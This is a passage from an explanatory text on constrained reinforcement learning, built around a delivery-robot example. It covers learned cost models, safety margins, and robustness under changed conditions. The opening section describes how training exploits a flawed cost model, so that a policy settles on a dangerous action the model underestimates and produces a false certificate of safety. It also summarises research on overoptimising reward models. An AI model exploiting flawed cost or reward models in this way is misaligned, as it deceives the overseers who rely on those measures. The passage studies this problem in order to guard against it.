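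### Exploited cost models

So far, the developer could observe the cost of a run. Safe RLHF instead estimates it with a learned cost model. An error in such a model can do more damage than random noise would, because training may push the policy toward outputs whose cost the model underestimates.

Suppose the delivery robot's cost model counts near misses in front of the robot but leaves out most of those behind it. A new policy, Reverse, has a reward of 12 and a true cost of 12, but the model estimates its cost at 2. That estimate is below the limit of 4, so the multiplier falls to zero and training settles on Reverse, even though its true cost is three times the limit. More test runs don't help, because the model has the same error in each one. The result is a false certificate of safety, similar to the false certificate of optimality that column generation produced when its oracle missed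 Fast.

Most experiments on this problem concern reward models. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one reward model in place of human judgement and trained other reward models on its labels. They then optimised language models against these imperfect copies. The scores the copies gave kept rising, while the scores the original gave rose and then fell. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues applied constraints to this problem in 2023. They combined several reward models into one reward, looked for the score on each model beyond which true performance declines, and used multipliers to keep training from exceeding it. The developer needs a trusted measure of performance to find these limits.

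A cost model can also use conservative estimates. Zhang and colleagues train two networks to predict future cost and use the higher prediction, which helps whenever at least one of them predicts the danger. If both underestimate the cost of the near misses behind the robot, the higher prediction is still too low.

Another option is to extend Cotter and colleagues' idea by training the policy on the cost model but updating the multiplier from costs that people have checked. In the example, the multiplier would rise to 6, where Safe and Reverse tie according to the cost model. The policy would then settle around a mixture that uses Reverse one time in three, with a true cost of 4 and a reward of 4. This meets the limit, though an even mixture of Safe and Fast would earn 5. But if the model gave Reverse a cost of 0, Reverse would beat Safe at every value of the multiplier, which would rise forever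 without making the robot safer.

### Stricter limits in training

A developer who knows the likely error can train with a limit that is stricter by some margin $\kappa$. The loss in reward depends on how easily a policy can meet the original limit. If some policy meets it with a margin of $\varphi$, mixing a share $\kappa/\varphi$ of that policy into the best policy under the original limit is enough to meet the stricter one. The reward therefore falls by at most $\kappa/\varphi$ times the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward.

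Safe meets the delivery robot's limit of 4 with a margin of 4. If the developer lowers the limit by 0.4, the robot can use Safe in a tenth of its runs and toss the fair coin in the rest. Its average cost then falls from 4 to 3.6, and its average reward falls from 5 to 4.5. If the original limit were 0.4, the same reduction would leave only Safe, which earns no reward.

*Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) uses such a margin to cancel the error that remains when training stops. For problems with finitely many states and actions, the required margin shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of samples, so the loss of reward shrinks too. To come within $\epsilon$ of the best reward, the method needs a number of samples proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$, apart from logarithmic factors.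 The previous method with zero violation needed a number proportional to $1/\epsilon^5$. Making $\epsilon$ ten times smaller takes about 100 times as many samples with the newer method, compared with 100,000 times as many with the previous one.

The result applies only to the expected cost of the final policy, averaged over the randomness of training, so the robot can still break its limit. It doesn't limit the cost while the robot is learning. The method also has to be able to try any action in any state, which usually requires a simulator.

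*Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Bedi and Aggarwal, 2023) extends the approach to policies with general parameters, such as neural networks. The method needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$ runs, again ignoring logarithmic factors, and the reward also falls short by an amount that depends on how well the network can represent the best policy. Zero violation now applies to the average over all the policies that training produces, so it doesn't rule out switching between Fast and Safe.

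The experiments were small. The earlier method controlled a queue of at most five customers, and the later one solved a random problem with ten states and five actions. In both, the margin removed the violation and left the reward almost unchanged.

A margin can also cover sampling error. If an estimate from a developer's second dataset can be off by 3.6 percentage points, making the limit 3.6 points stricter compensates for that error. Choosing a margin for unfamiliar conditions is harder, because the training data don't show how large the error will be.

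### When conditions change

The guarantees from samples assume that the system will face the same mix of situations in deployment as in training. Suppose the delivery robot trains in a quiet warehouse and then works in a crowded one, where Fast has a cost of 12 instead of 8. The fair coin now has an expected cost of 6, which is 50% over the limit.

Robust optimisation, the usual answer in operations research, requires a solution to meet its constraints for every case in an uncertainty set chosen in advance. If Fast's cost could be anything from 8 to 12, the robot may use Fast in only a third of its runs. It then stays within the limit in both warehouses, but its reward falls from 5 to 3.33, and in the quiet warehouse it uses only 2.67 of the 4 units allowed. A wider set gives more protection but lowers the reward further. Boero and colleagues point out that the user has to specify the set,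 whereas a learning method has to work from samples of an unknown distribution.

*Ensuring Fairness Beyond the Training Data* (2020) builds such a set from the training data. Its classifier has to be fair on the data as collected and on many reweighted versions, in which some people count more and others less. An adversary looks for the version and the pair of groups with the largest difference in treatment and puts the highest allowed multiplier on that difference, much like the auditor that searched for unfairly treated subgroups. This protects against changes in the proportions of different kinds of people, but it can't protect people unlike anyone in the training data, because reweighting can't add them.

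Developers can also generate the difficult cases. Chamon and Ribeiro trained a network that recognised 93.5 percent of clothing images but failed on every test image after small pixel changes chosen to mislead it. They then limited its average loss on altered images, which made the network more robust but somewhat less accurate on unaltered ones. When all the alterations in training had the same strength, performance still dropped abruptly under stronger alterations. Training on a range of strengths made the decline more gradual.

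The multiplier can also keep adapting after deployment, as it does in state augmentation. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* tests policies on tasks that differ from those in training. In three of the five environments, goals and hazards move from near the centre in training to near the edges in the test. In the other two, the robot faces an unknown speed limit. The network's weights stay fixed, but a second output predicts each action's immediate cost, and a multiplier makes costly actions less likely. The usual rule updates the multiplier after every run.

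With the multiplier, the average cost was lower in all five environments, and the average final reward was lower in four. The method doesn't guarantee that the robot will stay within its budget. It predicts only the cost of the next step, so it may not detect an action that leads to trouble later. The multiplier also starts at zero in each new deployment, so it provides no protection in the first run.
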